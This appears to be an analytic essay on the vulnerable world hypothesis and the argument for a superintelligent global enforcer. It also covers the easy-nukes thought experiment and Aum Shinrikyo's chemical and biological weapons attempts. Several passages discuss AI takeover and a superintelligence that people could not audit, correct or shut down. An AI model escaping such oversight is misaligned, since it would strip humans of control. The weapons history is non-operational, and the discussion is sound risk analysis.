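# The vulnerable world hypothesis as a case for a superintelligent global enforcer

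## The hypothesis and the argument for an enforcer

The vulnerable world hypothesis is the claim that if technological progress continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world gains far stronger policing and global governance than it has ever had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, named the idea and gave it its first long analysis in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), published in the journal *Global Policy*. Some writers have since extended his reasoning to conclude that only a superintelligence, an AI that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field, could do the policing.

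Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a large urn without being able to put them back, since we cannot un-invent a technology. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed blessings or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls, some grey ones and so far no black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck because nobody was steering technology policy with black balls in mind. His main example of a black ball is an imagined history in which anyone could have built a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

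### What the hypothesis claims

Bostrom's formal statement has a condition at each end. If technological development continues, civilization will at some point attain a set of capabilities that make its devastation "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition is today's world order, and it has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make an illegal act virtually impossible for an individual or small group, even an act that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
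- The world has no reliable mechanism for solving global coordination problems, least of all where states see vital security interests at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50 per cent in world GDP lasting over a decade. Modern disasters have fallen well short of both thresholds. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza together killed less than half that share of humanity, and the Great Depression cut world output by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm would outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies. Someone who deeply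 distrusts state surveillance might still accept a great deal of it to prevent the occasional destruction of a whole region.

Bostrom regards the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks the evidence doesn't justify confidence that it is false. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that it is extremely unlikely that any attainable set of capabilities would make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even under semi-anarchic conditions. He treats the two hypotheses as ends of a continuum and uses an example to show why the question is hard to settle. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand, each grain thinly coated in inert oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would barely know what fire is. But magnesium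 burns hot enough to split carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so an intense spark and a little oxygen might set the whole surface alight. The inhabitants would need to know a good deal of chemistry to suspect this danger, and by then starting the fire would be trivial.

Nielsen argues that such a recipe could exist even though nature hasn't stumbled on it on Earth, because chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, whereas a person who understands the subject knows where to search. This answers an objection to the hypothesis but doesn't make it more likely, since a planet can look safe to the people living on it whether or not it is vulnerable.

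### Four types of vulnerability

Bostrom sorts the possible black balls by what would go wrong.

- In a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual would very probably devastate civilization with it. Ease and destructiveness trade off: the world might survive a method by which five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear device in a year, but probably not for long if the same effort yielded a pathogen able to kill billions from a single release.
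- In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors, chiefly states, can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. Bostrom's example is a nuclear stand-off in which whoever strikes first escapes retaliation.
- In a Type-2b vulnerability, a great many actors each have an incentive to do slight damage, and the damage adds up. Here he imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions warm the planet by 15 or 20 degrees.
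- In a Type-0 vulnerability, a technology carries a hidden risk, and well-coordinated people set off the disaster because they misjudged it, as when a physics experiment unexpectedly converts the planet into an exotic form of matter.

The case for universal policing rests mainly on Type-1, because survival depends on stopping particular individuals before they act only in that type. A state can, by contrast, punish polluters afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. The case for global governance rests mainly on Type-2a, because even perfect control within every country would not restrain the governments themselves. Bostrom grants that such control could make matters worse, since the bloodiest wars have drawn on the modern state's power to tax, conscript and persuade. Type-1 cases also call for global governance. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, a country that declined to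 monitor its citizens, perhaps because its constitution protects privacy, would endanger everyone else. Bostrom likens such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists.

### Four routes to stabilization

By "stabilizing" the world, Bostrom means changing its order enough that an existing vulnerability does not end in catastrophe. He considers four ways to do this: restrict technological development, change people's motives, establish extremely effective preventive policing, and establish effective global governance. Preventive policing here means using monitoring and interception to stop forbidden acts before they happen.

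Bostrom dismisses a general halt to technology because it would require invention to nearly stop everywhere, and he thinks permanent stagnation would itself be a catastrophe. He prefers selective restraint. For example, researchers could choose not to develop laser methods of enriching uranium, which would make bomb material easier to produce and nuclear power only slightly cheaper. More broadly, funders and governments could slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones so that protection arrives first. Bostrom calls this differential technological development. It gains time, and a few months might matter, but it cannot remove a vulnerability in which attack keeps its advantage over defence however far technology advances.

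Nielsen also sees a gap in Bostrom addressing the principle of differential development to altruistic researchers, funders and legislators, since safety is largely a public good that markets undersupply. Nielsen would look for institutions that make protection profitable, such as taxes on technologies that harm third parties. It is unsettled whether anyone can design such institutions. This matters because the better differential development works, the fewer black balls a police force would have to deal with.

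Changing people's motives helps least against Type-1 vulnerabilities. If one capable person with apocalyptic aims is enough to destroy civilization, reducing the number of such people achieves nothing until it reaches zero. Even where destruction would take many of them, Bostrom estimates that halving their number would remove only 5 or 10 per cent of the risk. Nobody knows how many destroyers a given black ball would need, so he spreads his uncertainty evenly over several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of destroyers reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, which prevents destruction only if the old number was just enough and the new one is too few. Such cases make up about 5 per cent of the total if the uncertainty spans six orders of magnitude, and about 10 per cent if it spans three. Changing motives is more promising for Type-2a, where the relevant actors may be a handful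 of governments. Screening laboratory staff could also help for the few years in which a new technique remains confined to specialists.

Narrower measures have similar limits. Censors may suppress a discovery, but other scientists can make it again. Controls on materials work for plutonium but not for ingredients that are already widely available. Deterrence works on people who mind the penalty, and the apocalyptic residual by definition includes people who do not. That leaves policing and governance, which Bostrom thinks are together sufficient to stabilize most vulnerabilities.

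Bostrom argues that preventive policing and global governance may have to be in place before any specific black ball comes into view, because there might not be time to build them afterward. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that annihilation was possible and could have saved trillions of dollars by disarming, yet decades of effort achieved only limited reductions. Negotiation takes time even when the stakes are plain, and one reluctant country can hold up the rest, though Bostrom acknowledges that governments did deal successfully with the depletion of the ozone layer. The warning might also be very short. If a laboratory published a result and a blogger explained how anyone could turn it into a weapon, the authorities might have only days or hours to respond, and no state could build a reliable system for watching its whole population in that time.

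Bostrom's compromise is to build the capacity for surveillance and interception in advance and hold it mostly in reserve. He concedes that this risks "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could use the system for repression. He replies that a careful project begun in calm times might forestall a cruder one begun in panic. That is possible, but only if the early project really is more careful and its safeguards outlast the people who designed them. Society would also bear the burden of building the system even if no black ball ever turned up.

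### The argument for an enforcer

Put as a chain of premises, with the later steps added, the case for a superintelligent enforcer, an agent with the power to detect and stop civilization-threatening acts anywhere in the world, runs as follows:

1. Some attainable technology would let a few people devastate civilization.
2. Some people would use it.
3. Secrecy, restraint, deterrence and defence cannot stop them all.
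4. Survival therefore needs near-perfect interception everywhere, including in states that refuse it.
5. Human institutions cannot supply such interception, or nobody could safely trust them with it.
6. A superintelligence could supply it and would be safe to trust.
7. Building a superintelligence as enforcer is therefore better than the alternatives.

Premises 1 and 2 can imply a serious danger even if almost nobody is murderous. John Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel whose main worry is engineered disease, gives a formula for this danger in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021). Suppose that N people know how to end civilization and that each has the same independent chance P of doing it in any year. Civilization then survives a year with probability (1 − P)^N, and its median remaining lifetime in years is ln(0.5) / (N × ln(1 − P)). With 3,000 such people and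 a one-in-a-million chance each, the median is 231 years. With 30,000 it is 23 years. Sotos chose the one-in-a-million figure for illustration and suspects it is too low, so the calculation is not a forecast, but it shows how fast the danger grows as a skill spreads.

The same formula quantifies "near-perfect" in premise 4. Stopping 99 of every 100 attempts would raise the median from 23 years to about 2,300. If the skill then spread from 30,000 people to 3 million, the same interception rate would bring the median back to 23 years. How good an enforcer has to be therefore depends on how far the first three premises hold, and modest success with access controls or vaccines would lower the standard considerably.

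Bostrom argues only as far as premise 4, and even that argument is conditional, because he does not assert that a black ball exists. He claims there is a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning one that other considerations can outweigh, and says its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance", and he leaves the well-known dangers of surveillance and world government mostly undiscussed, though he insists that they matter. The practical steps he suggests first are modest, such as tracking key biotechnology equipment and vetting laboratory staff. He does not propose a machine ruler. Even in his most extreme illustration, a monitoring device that everyone wears, software flags suspicious behaviour and human officers decide how to respond. One of his notes mentions an AI police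 force, but as something that might free a murderous government from the fear of revolt.

Premises 5 to 7 come from others, although some of the vocabulary comes from an earlier essay by Bostrom. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a friendly superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. The machine might stay almost invisible in daily life and act only as a "subtle enforcer" of certain background conditions, such as security. Bostrom argued that a singleton could end arms races, but that if it went bad, the whole civilization would go bad with it, and there would be no healthier neighbour to overtake it, take in its refugees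 or serve as a model for reform. He thought it more likely than not that some singleton would eventually form, but he was not endorsing a machine singleton by predicting this.

Torres (2019) takes the step from possibility to recommendation, arguing in *Superintelligence and the future of governance* that a world order run by a friendly superintelligence is the only plausible escape. Torres reaches premise 5 by arguing that the technologies that empower small groups also erode the state's ability to enforce its laws. Bostrom is more hopeful about enforcement. He finds it plausible that a state making full use of existing surveillance technology could already stabilize a considerable part of the Type-1 range, and he expects the technology to improve. If he is right, the first half of premise 5 is doubtful, and the argument has to rely on the second half, that the power would not be safe in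 human hands.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, independently supports that second half. It describes how a global government with no rival states, and with AI to help entrench it, might keep its constitution in force for an extremely long time. It also counts takeover by AI, and takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, among the great dangers of the period. Fear of permanent, unaccountable rule is as good a reason to keep this power from a machine as from a human world government, unless the machine differs in some way that people can check.

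Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, doubts that they could. Rost judges a superintelligence with limited governing authority by six standards that political theorists and AI safety researchers apply to powerful agents, including accountability, freedom from domination, and the ability of the governed to correct or shut down the authority. Rost finds that it fails four of them structurally. Better institutional design might repair two of the failures, the tendency of its remit to grow and its fragility under stress. The other two are harder to repair. People could not follow its reasons, so it could not justify its decisions to them, and it would permanently outclass them, so they could not effectively contest what it did. Rost adds that the usual checks on power would weaken together because they all depend on the same human capacity for oversight.

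A defender of the enforcer can accept much of this and still argue that an illegitimate order is better than a devastated civilization. Bostrom allows for that argument when he notes that the hypothesis alone does not require stabilization to come by fully legitimate means. But the argument does not address safety. If nobody can audit or correct the enforcer, premise 6 depends entirely on having solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its makers intended, before handing over control.

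*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)*, a research agenda, lists among its open questions how little intervention in other countries, such as AI-enabled surveillance, would keep the world stable. It notes that after a successful American national project, this question could be handed to superintelligent systems. It also warns that racing through an intelligence explosion is likely to go very wrong. Bostrom had observed in a note that competition to build superintelligence could itself be a Type-2a vulnerability, if a leading developer must choose between launching an unsafe system and losing its lead to someone more reckless.

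Sotos rejects premise 7, calling an urgently built guardian superintelligence "a literal *deus ex machina*" and the pinnacle of hubris. He also turns Bostrom's point about timing against the enforcer. A superintelligence must excel in practically every field, including biotechnology, so software good enough to help design a pandemic should exist before the guardian does. This shows only that such software will arrive no later than the guardian, because a single general system might acquire both abilities at once. But if specialised tools come first, people will have to get through the most dangerous years with the institutions dismissed in premise 5.

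## The "easy nukes" thought experiment

The case for an enforcer starts from the premise that some attainable technology would let a few people devastate civilization. Bostrom does not claim to know of one. He illustrates the idea with a scenario he calls "easy nukes", in which he changes one fact about nuclear physics and works out the consequences.

### A different 1933

In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed extracting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the principle behind both reactors and bombs. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a bomb needed only an electric current through a metal object between two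 sheets of glass. In this version, Szilard realizes what he has discovered and wants to keep it from being discovered by anyone else.

The imagined Szilard tries secrecy first. Few physicists will stop publishing unless he explains why, but explaining would reveal the secret. The real Szilard faced a milder form of this problem when he persuaded some colleagues to hold back work on fission but met resistance from others. In the imagined history, physics keeps advancing until any inventive science student could work out the secret.

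Szilard then goes to Einstein, and together they convince President Roosevelt, who bans nuclear physics outside guarded government laboratories. The government has to defend the ban in court and in Congress without revealing the reason for it. Universities close their physics departments, and the dismissed students and lecturers wonder why. Some guess correctly. A few of those tell friends to impress them, and somebody may publish on principle, believing that the ban does more harm than openness would. Bostrom notes that when many people can each release a secret independently, the chance that at least one of them will do so approaches certainty as their number grows. If 100 people know and each has a 2 per cent chance of telling, there is an 87 per cent chance that the secret gets out. As a real precedent for publishing on principle, he cites the American magazine *The Progressive*, which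 published secrets of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy. Even a ban that held perfectly in the United States would not stop physicists abroad from making the same discovery.

That leaves confiscation, which would probably become politically possible only after a few cities had been destroyed. Metal could not be banned, because no civilization can do without it. The authorities could ban glass, but shards would remain for years, and they could seize batteries and magnets, but some people would have hidden theirs. Nihilists, extortionists, and people motivated by revenge or curiosity would destroy many more cities. The survivors would abandon the rest and live without glass or electricity, under a regime of police raids, paid informants and on-the-spot execution for possessing the wrong materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario.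 In the pessimistic one, factions would fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody could assemble a bomb from the ruins, and the danger would return as soon as someone relearned how to make sheet glass and electric generators.

Secrecy and the research ban fail because people talk and other scientists can repeat a discovery, which is true of most science. Confiscation fails only because Bostrom chose ingredients that are everywhere. Real nuclear bombs need a scarce material that governments can guard, which is partly why only nine states have them. The story therefore supports the argument's third premise, that access controls and secrecy cannot stop everyone, but only for technologies with common ingredients.

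### Ease and destructiveness

Bostrom then varies how hard the weapon is to make and how much harm one use does. In "very easy nukes", anyone can make a portable thermonuclear bomb at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and civilization is plainly vulnerable. In two other cases, making the weapon takes five semi-skilled people a year. In "moderately easy nukes", they get one bulky device of a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, although a well-funded group such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo would become much more dangerous. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the team gets a pathogen that kills billions, and civilization would probably last only a few years.

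A Type-1 vulnerability exists if it is extremely easy to do moderate harm or moderately easy to do extreme harm. In the first case, the danger comes from the number of people who might act. One person with a simple recipe for a hydrogen bomb could hardly build hundreds of them and carry them to hundreds of cities without getting caught. But hundreds of people might each destroy one city, without needing to coordinate or even know of each other.

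Bostrom's threshold is the death of 15 per cent of humanity, or 1.23 billion of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people. If each successful attack kills a million people, reaching the threshold takes about 1,230 successful attacks. If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are 8,200 potential attackers, and 15 per cent of them have to succeed. If only one person in 100 million belongs to it, there are 82 potential attackers, and even if all of them succeed, they kill at most 82 million people, or 1 per cent of humanity, far below the threshold.

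Population size cancels out of the calculation. If *r* is the residual's share of humanity, *s* the share of attackers who succeed and *d* the number of deaths per success, the attacks cross the threshold when *r* × *s* × *d* is at least 0.15. The table shows how quickly the answer changes with *d*.

| Deaths per successful attack | Successes needed | Share of 8,200 attackers | Share of 82 attackers |
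|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1,230 | 15% | Out of reach |
| 10 million | 123 | 1.5% | Out of reach |
| 100 million | 13 | 0.16% | 16% |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.02% | 2.4% |

The same method separates the two "moderately easy" cases. If all 8,200 attackers somehow found each other and formed teams of five, there would be 1,640 teams. If each team built one small bomb a year and each bomb killed 50,000 people, they would kill 82 million people a year. They would need 15 years, with nobody stopping them, to reach the threshold. A single successful pathogen attack would reach it. Even if each team had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability that at least one would succeed would be about 81 per cent. With 82 attackers in 16 teams, that probability falls below 2 per cent.

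These sums are crude and could err in either direction. They leave out fallout, famine and the breakdown of order, which cause much of the damage in Bostrom's scenario. They also ignore his alternative threshold, a lasting fall in world output of more than half, which the loss of a few hundred major cities might well cause. But they assume a constant death toll per attack, which is unrealistic for bombs because the first attackers would hit crowded cities and people would have fled by the time of later attacks.

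### Two unmeasured numbers

The conclusion depends mainly on the deaths per attack and the size of the residual, meaning the people who can't be deterred, and nobody has measured either. Bostrom finds it plausible that the residual is more than one person in a million. He reasons that human characters and circumstances vary so widely that some small fraction of people will do almost any imprudent or immoral thing, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, and that more people would think of a nuclear attack once the first had become famous. He sees many of the same motives in malicious hackers, some of whom have crippled city services for ransom, but concedes that far fewer people would use a nuclear weapon than would hack a computer. This reasoning makes it believable that some people can't be deterred, but it can't establish whether they are one in a million or one in 100 million, and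 the conclusion depends on the difference.

The size of the residual may not be fixed either. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for *Global Policy*, the Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković compares the residual to the richest 1 per cent, a group whose members keep changing. He proposes that totalitarian rule creates a significant part of it. He names the effect after a scientist in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is not evidence about how people become mass killers, and Ćirković asks for research on the question. But if he is right, heavy surveillance could radicalize some of the people it was meant to stop, and a harsh enough regime might push the residual above one in 100 million.

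An earlier paper by Sotos, *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (2017), supposes that someone will one day find a way to end civilization with a genetic technique, and uses scientific authorship as a rough guide to how many people could carry it out. A search of the medical database PubMed for the years 2008 to 2015 found about 180,000 names with five or more publications on genetic techniques. Sotos had to assume the yearly chance that any given one of them would use the weapon. His formula gives civilization a median survival time of about 4 years if that chance is one in a million, and about 3,900 years if it is one in a billion. The count of authors is a weak proxy, since nobody can say who could use a technique that does not yet exist. The model also assumes that such a weapon will be found, so it provides no evidence that one will be.

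### Conceivable or real

The "easy nukes" thought experiment shows that an easily made weapon of mass destruction is conceivable and that familiar controls would fail against it. It gives no direct evidence that such a weapon remains to be discovered, and physicists know that the one it describes does not work.

Nielsen adds some physics that makes the scenario seem less remote. A kiloton of explosive yield is a little over 4 trillion joules, or about $50,000 worth of electricity at wholesale prices. By his estimate, the B83, a large American hydrogen bomb, cost only about $8,000 per kiloton in 2023 money, including its development. So energy is not what makes nuclear weapons hard to get. The bomb designer Ted Taylor told the writer John McPhee that anyone who had the plutonium could easily build a crude device able to bring down a skyscraper. Nielsen thinks humanity is fortunate that no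 easy way to make that material is known and that governments control its distribution.

He also tells of Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and was chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War. Leahy declared, as an expert in explosives, that the atomic bomb would never go off. He was confident because he knew conventional explosives well. His mistake is a reason to discount experts who find such a weapon absurd, but experts have also made the opposite mistake. In 1942 Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and calculations and then the first test showed that it would not.

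Nielsen argues that whether a recipe for mass destruction exists depends on the circumstances surrounding a technology as well as on physics. A molecule that would start a pandemic in one population may be harmless in another whose immune systems can make the right antibodies, and fire is much less of a threat in a city with fire brigades and building codes. This complicates premise 1, because the same discovery could be a black ball in one decade and an ordinary hazard in another.

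*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that cheap vaccines, masks or drugs could defeat an engineered pandemic without universal surveillance. A commenter replied that Bostrom's definition already rules this out, because a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it makes devastation extremely likely even with the protective equipment the world has. Both have a point, because ordinary defences fail by stipulation against anything that meets the definition, but whether a real pathogen would meet it is a separate question. Another commenter disputed the essay's assumption that people are safe if they discover a dangerous technology and its antidote together. An attacker may have to use the technology only once in one place, while defenders may have to deploy the antidote everywhere all the time. The essayist replied that the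 outcome depends more on relative costs, so that a virus at $5 per infection might call for a vaccine at $1 per dose, but admitted having no proof that every possible technology is compatible with civilization.

The economist Robin Hanson looks for evidence in the historical record instead. In a blog post, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), he questions the common belief that technology keeps making it easier for small groups to do great damage, whether with guns, germs, planes or computers. He grants that Bostrom does not claim the world is in fact vulnerable. Hanson had yet to see a data series showing such a trend for any of these harms. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who had plotted an index of the lethality of weapons through history. The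 index rises extremely fast up to the hydrogen bomb, but an assault rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg had found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do.

These are informal remarks from 2018 and earlier, and one of Hanson's readers fairly objected to measuring by the dollar, because a thief does not pay what the weapon cost to develop. Still, the remarks weaken any claim that the world is moving steadily towards easy nukes. They are weaker evidence against Bostrom's own version, in which a sudden discovery creates the danger. In his imagined 1932, before the discovery, a chart of the explosive power available to one person would also have looked flat.

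### Whether the hypothesis can be tested

A sceptic might object that the hypothesis cannot be refuted. It predicts devastation "at some point" without giving a date, so another safe century would not count against it. It applies only if technological development continues and the world stays in the semi-anarchic condition, so a world that halts research or builds strong global policing would not test it. The predicted devastation is also "extremely likely" rather than certain, so a civilization that acquired the dangerous capability and survived could have been lucky.

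Nielsen largely agrees. He argues that the hypothesis is not empirically testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies, far more than anyone could explore. Inventing a cheap device that wiped everyone out would in principle refute the rival Friendly World Hypothesis, but it would not show that the outcome had been nearly inevitable, and the answer would come too late to use. He still thinks people can judge the hypothesis more or less plausible from what they know about fire, pandemics and nuclear weapons, all of which would have been hard to foresee. He acknowledges that people with different training reach very different judgments this way. A physicist who has seen simple rules produce astonishing effects may think a hidden recipe for ruin is quite likely, while an economist may not.

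Nobody can survey every possible invention, but researchers can ask whether a specified technique would work, who could use it and what would stop it. Ćirković argues that this work has to come before any verdict on the hypothesis. He objects to the image of the urn because it treats invention as a blind draw. Bostrom at one point imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, but Ćirković thinks this changes little. He wants researchers to map possible technologies by working out which ones known physics allows, which discoveries lead to which others and where the dangerous ones lie, so that society could leave those alone. A good mechanic, he says, knows which of a car's thousands of parts tend to fail, so he does not replace the whole car.

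The mechanic, however, has seen the same car break down many times, and nobody has seen a civilization destroyed by a technology that is still unknown. Ćirković recognizes that the space may be too complex to map. He responds by listing experts who wrongly called things impossible, such as Auguste Comte, who thought nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of, and he puts the burden of proof on the sceptic. He acknowledges that this does not show the problem is solvable. Calculating effects in advance had mixed results for nuclear tests. Calculations correctly ruled out Teller's concern that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere, but in 1954 American scientists predicted a yield of about 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo bomb and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would contribute nothing.

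Looking for black balls is also dangerous. After Taylor's hints appeared in print, the physicist Peter Zimmerman worked out the design, and Nielsen suspects that for some recipes, knowing that they exist is nearly enough to find them. He is tempted to prove that one is possible, but thinks scientists should resist that temptation. Anyone who published a map of black balls would be in the position of Szilard, who could not explain the danger without spreading it, but if the map were kept secret, everyone else would be unable to check the evidence for policing them.

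Bostrom replies to doubters that it would be "unreasonable, given the available evidence, to be at all confident" that the hypothesis is false. That is a good answer to someone who is sure the world is safe, but it doesn't settle how much to do about the danger. By his own account, the reason for stronger policing grows in proportion to the hypothesis's probability, so someone who puts that probability at 2 per cent has a reason one twenty-fifth as strong as someone who puts it at 50 per cent. Hanson cites the lawyers' saying that bad cases make bad law, and warns against building policy around unlikely extremes because the other side has unlikely extremes too. Nobody can be confident that a world authority with unlimited powers of surveillance would never become a permanent tyranny, so anyone who uses the possibility of easy nukes to justify an enforcer needs at least a rough estimate of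 both risks.

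## Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at mass killing

Nobody can observe how people would behave in a world of easy nukes, but some people have tried to kill vast numbers with the weapons they could get. The best-documented are the leaders of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect that began working on biological and chemical weapons in 1990 and released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. Their history tests the argument's second premise, that someone would use a means of devastating civilization.

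Most of the inside account comes from Danzig, Sageman and colleagues (2012), in *オウム真理教*, the Japanese second edition of a study that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, first published in 2011. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, and his team interviewed imprisoned members, many of whom had been sentenced to death. The prison allowed at most an hour per interview and no recordings. The head of the biological programme would not talk, so the team relied on other members, some of whom saw only part of the work, to explain why that programme failed.

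### From yoga to mass murder

The founder, Chizuo Matsumoto, was a nearly blind acupuncturist who opened a yoga studio in Tokyo in 1984 and later called himself Shoko Asahara. He soon claimed a mission to save the world, and taught that 30,000 enlightened monks and nuns could avert a coming catastrophe. By the end of 1989 he had 390. As the target came to look unattainable, he taught that only his followers would survive the catastrophe, and then that they should cause it. Before the parliamentary election of February 1990, he reasoned that defeat would be a divine sign to proceed with destruction. The sect ran 25 candidates and spent about $7 million, and Asahara won 1,783 of about 500,000 votes. He then ordered his aides to obtain a biological weapon.

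Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, had more resources than most terrorists. According to Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, had some two dozen properties, and was willing to spend millions of dollars on weapons. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995) says that the Russian branch, begun in 1991, quickly became the sect's largest. The inner circle included a physicist, a chemist, a physician and a former doctoral student in virology. About a dozen of these insiders carried out the crimes, while ordinary members staffed the production sites, often without knowing what they were making.

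Aum Shinrikyo began killing to conceal an accidental death. In 1988 a follower drowned during training, and Asahara, who was about to apply for the group's legal recognition as a religion, had the body burned in secret. A friend of the dead man knew about it and wanted to leave, so in February 1989 Asahara had him strangled. That November, six followers murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer acting for members' families, along with his wife and their one-year-old son. Asahara justified the killings with a doctrine that an enlightened person may kill sinners to save them from a worse rebirth.

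The threat of punishment helped hold the group together. A few days after the Sakamoto murders, Asahara had an aide read the killers the criminal law that applied to them, under which the penalty was death. One of them, the physician Tomomasa Nakagawa, had become anxious and depressed. Asahara shut him for a month in a cell barely long enough to lie down in, where recordings of Asahara's sermons played day and night. Nakagawa answered "Unfortunately, no" when Danzig and his colleagues asked him two decades later whether any of the later violence had troubled him.

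### Motive without competence

The biological programme failed completely. In 1990 the sect sent out trucks to spray what it believed was a deadly agent around two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament building, the Imperial Palace and the headquarters of a rival religion. Asahara gathered about 1,000 people on the distant island of Ishigaki, telling his followers they had to attend to escape a coming disaster. Nobody fell ill, and the authorities noticed nothing. One member had fallen into a vat of the product and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of poisoning. The sect tried again in 1993 with a second agent, which also harmed no one.

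Much of the failure came from how the sect was run. The leaders did the key tasks themselves to keep them secret, which excluded people with the right skills. Rank depended on devotion to Asahara, so he gave authority and money to people who were poorly qualified to judge technical work. The sect preferred to make what it could have bought, and it went ahead with attacks without good evidence that its weapons worked. It also spread its efforts over plasma guns, giant mirrors in space, an earthquake machine and a plan to prospect for uranium in Australia. The head of the programme had studied viruses but lacked the practical experience needed to work with bacteria. Laboratory trials have begun to test whether AI can now supply such experience.

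Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the Danzig study, concludes that any one of several failures would have defeated the programme. Asahara decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

The chemical programme did kill people. In 1994 members released sarin in a residential neighbourhood in Matsumoto, killing seven people (Olson 1999). Danzig and colleagues count 13 deaths in the Tokyo subway attack the next year, with some 6,000 people treated in hospital, while the Council on Foreign Relations profile *Aum Shinrikyo* gives 12 deaths. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is 1.23 billion deaths, or about 95 million attacks that each kill 13 people.

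That comparison somewhat overstates the strength of the world's defences, because the sect was still improving. The interviewers concluded that it had made sarin in a laboratory but had not got its factory to work. Nakagawa thought it would have reached mass production within a few more years. Failures and accidents had not discouraged the leaders, and the study calls a terrorist group's early failures "less a source of comfort than a warning".

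### Missed warnings and the limits of deterrence

The police had several chances to stop the sect earlier. A sect badge lay in the Sakamotos' flat, and the lawyer's untouched wallet made robbery unlikely. But detectives did not visit the sect until 16 days after the murders, after Asahara and several of the killers had gone to Germany. In 1993 residents complained about a foul smell and a jelly-like substance falling around one of the sect's buildings. Officers took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

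Part of the explanation is legal. The Tokyo government had recognized the sect as a religious corporation in August 1989, after members petitioned, demonstrated and threatened to sue. The status gave it tax advantages and protection from state interference. Japan also had no law against making poison gas. *New CNAS Report on Aum Shinrikyo* (Wittes, 2011) reprints a passage by the columnist David Ignatius, who reports that the police had evidence of chemical weapons production but could not prosecute anyone for it. Legislators could outlaw the production of poison gas without watching the whole population.

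Even this lax policing delayed the sect's weapons programmes. In the autumn of 1990 officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase, unaware that the sect was building a chemical weapons plant on the site. The leadership took the arrests as a sign of an imminent raid and dismantled the sect's biological and chemical facilities. The biological work did not resume in earnest until 1992. Danzig and his colleagues conclude that police pressure can seriously hinder such programmes even when it fails to deter them.

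Bostrom notes that deterrence fails against people who would accept even certain punishment. Asahara's circle comes close to that description, since its members knew they faced execution and carried on. But they still cared about their own survival and freedom, because they hid from the police and took their followers to Ishigaki. Fear of discovery delayed them and changed their methods, but it did not change their aim.

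This weakens the step from premise 2 to universal policing, but only for weapons that are hard to make. The sect needed land, buildings, equipment and years of work, and each of these gave the police another chance to intervene. Someone who could build a bomb at home in an afternoon would give them almost no chance. The warnings also look clearer now than they did at the time. Danzig and his colleagues found the programmes difficult to reconstruct even after the trials and with members' help, and they think an investigator who understood part of what the sect was doing in the early 1990s would probably have drawn the wrong conclusion.

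### How rare such people are

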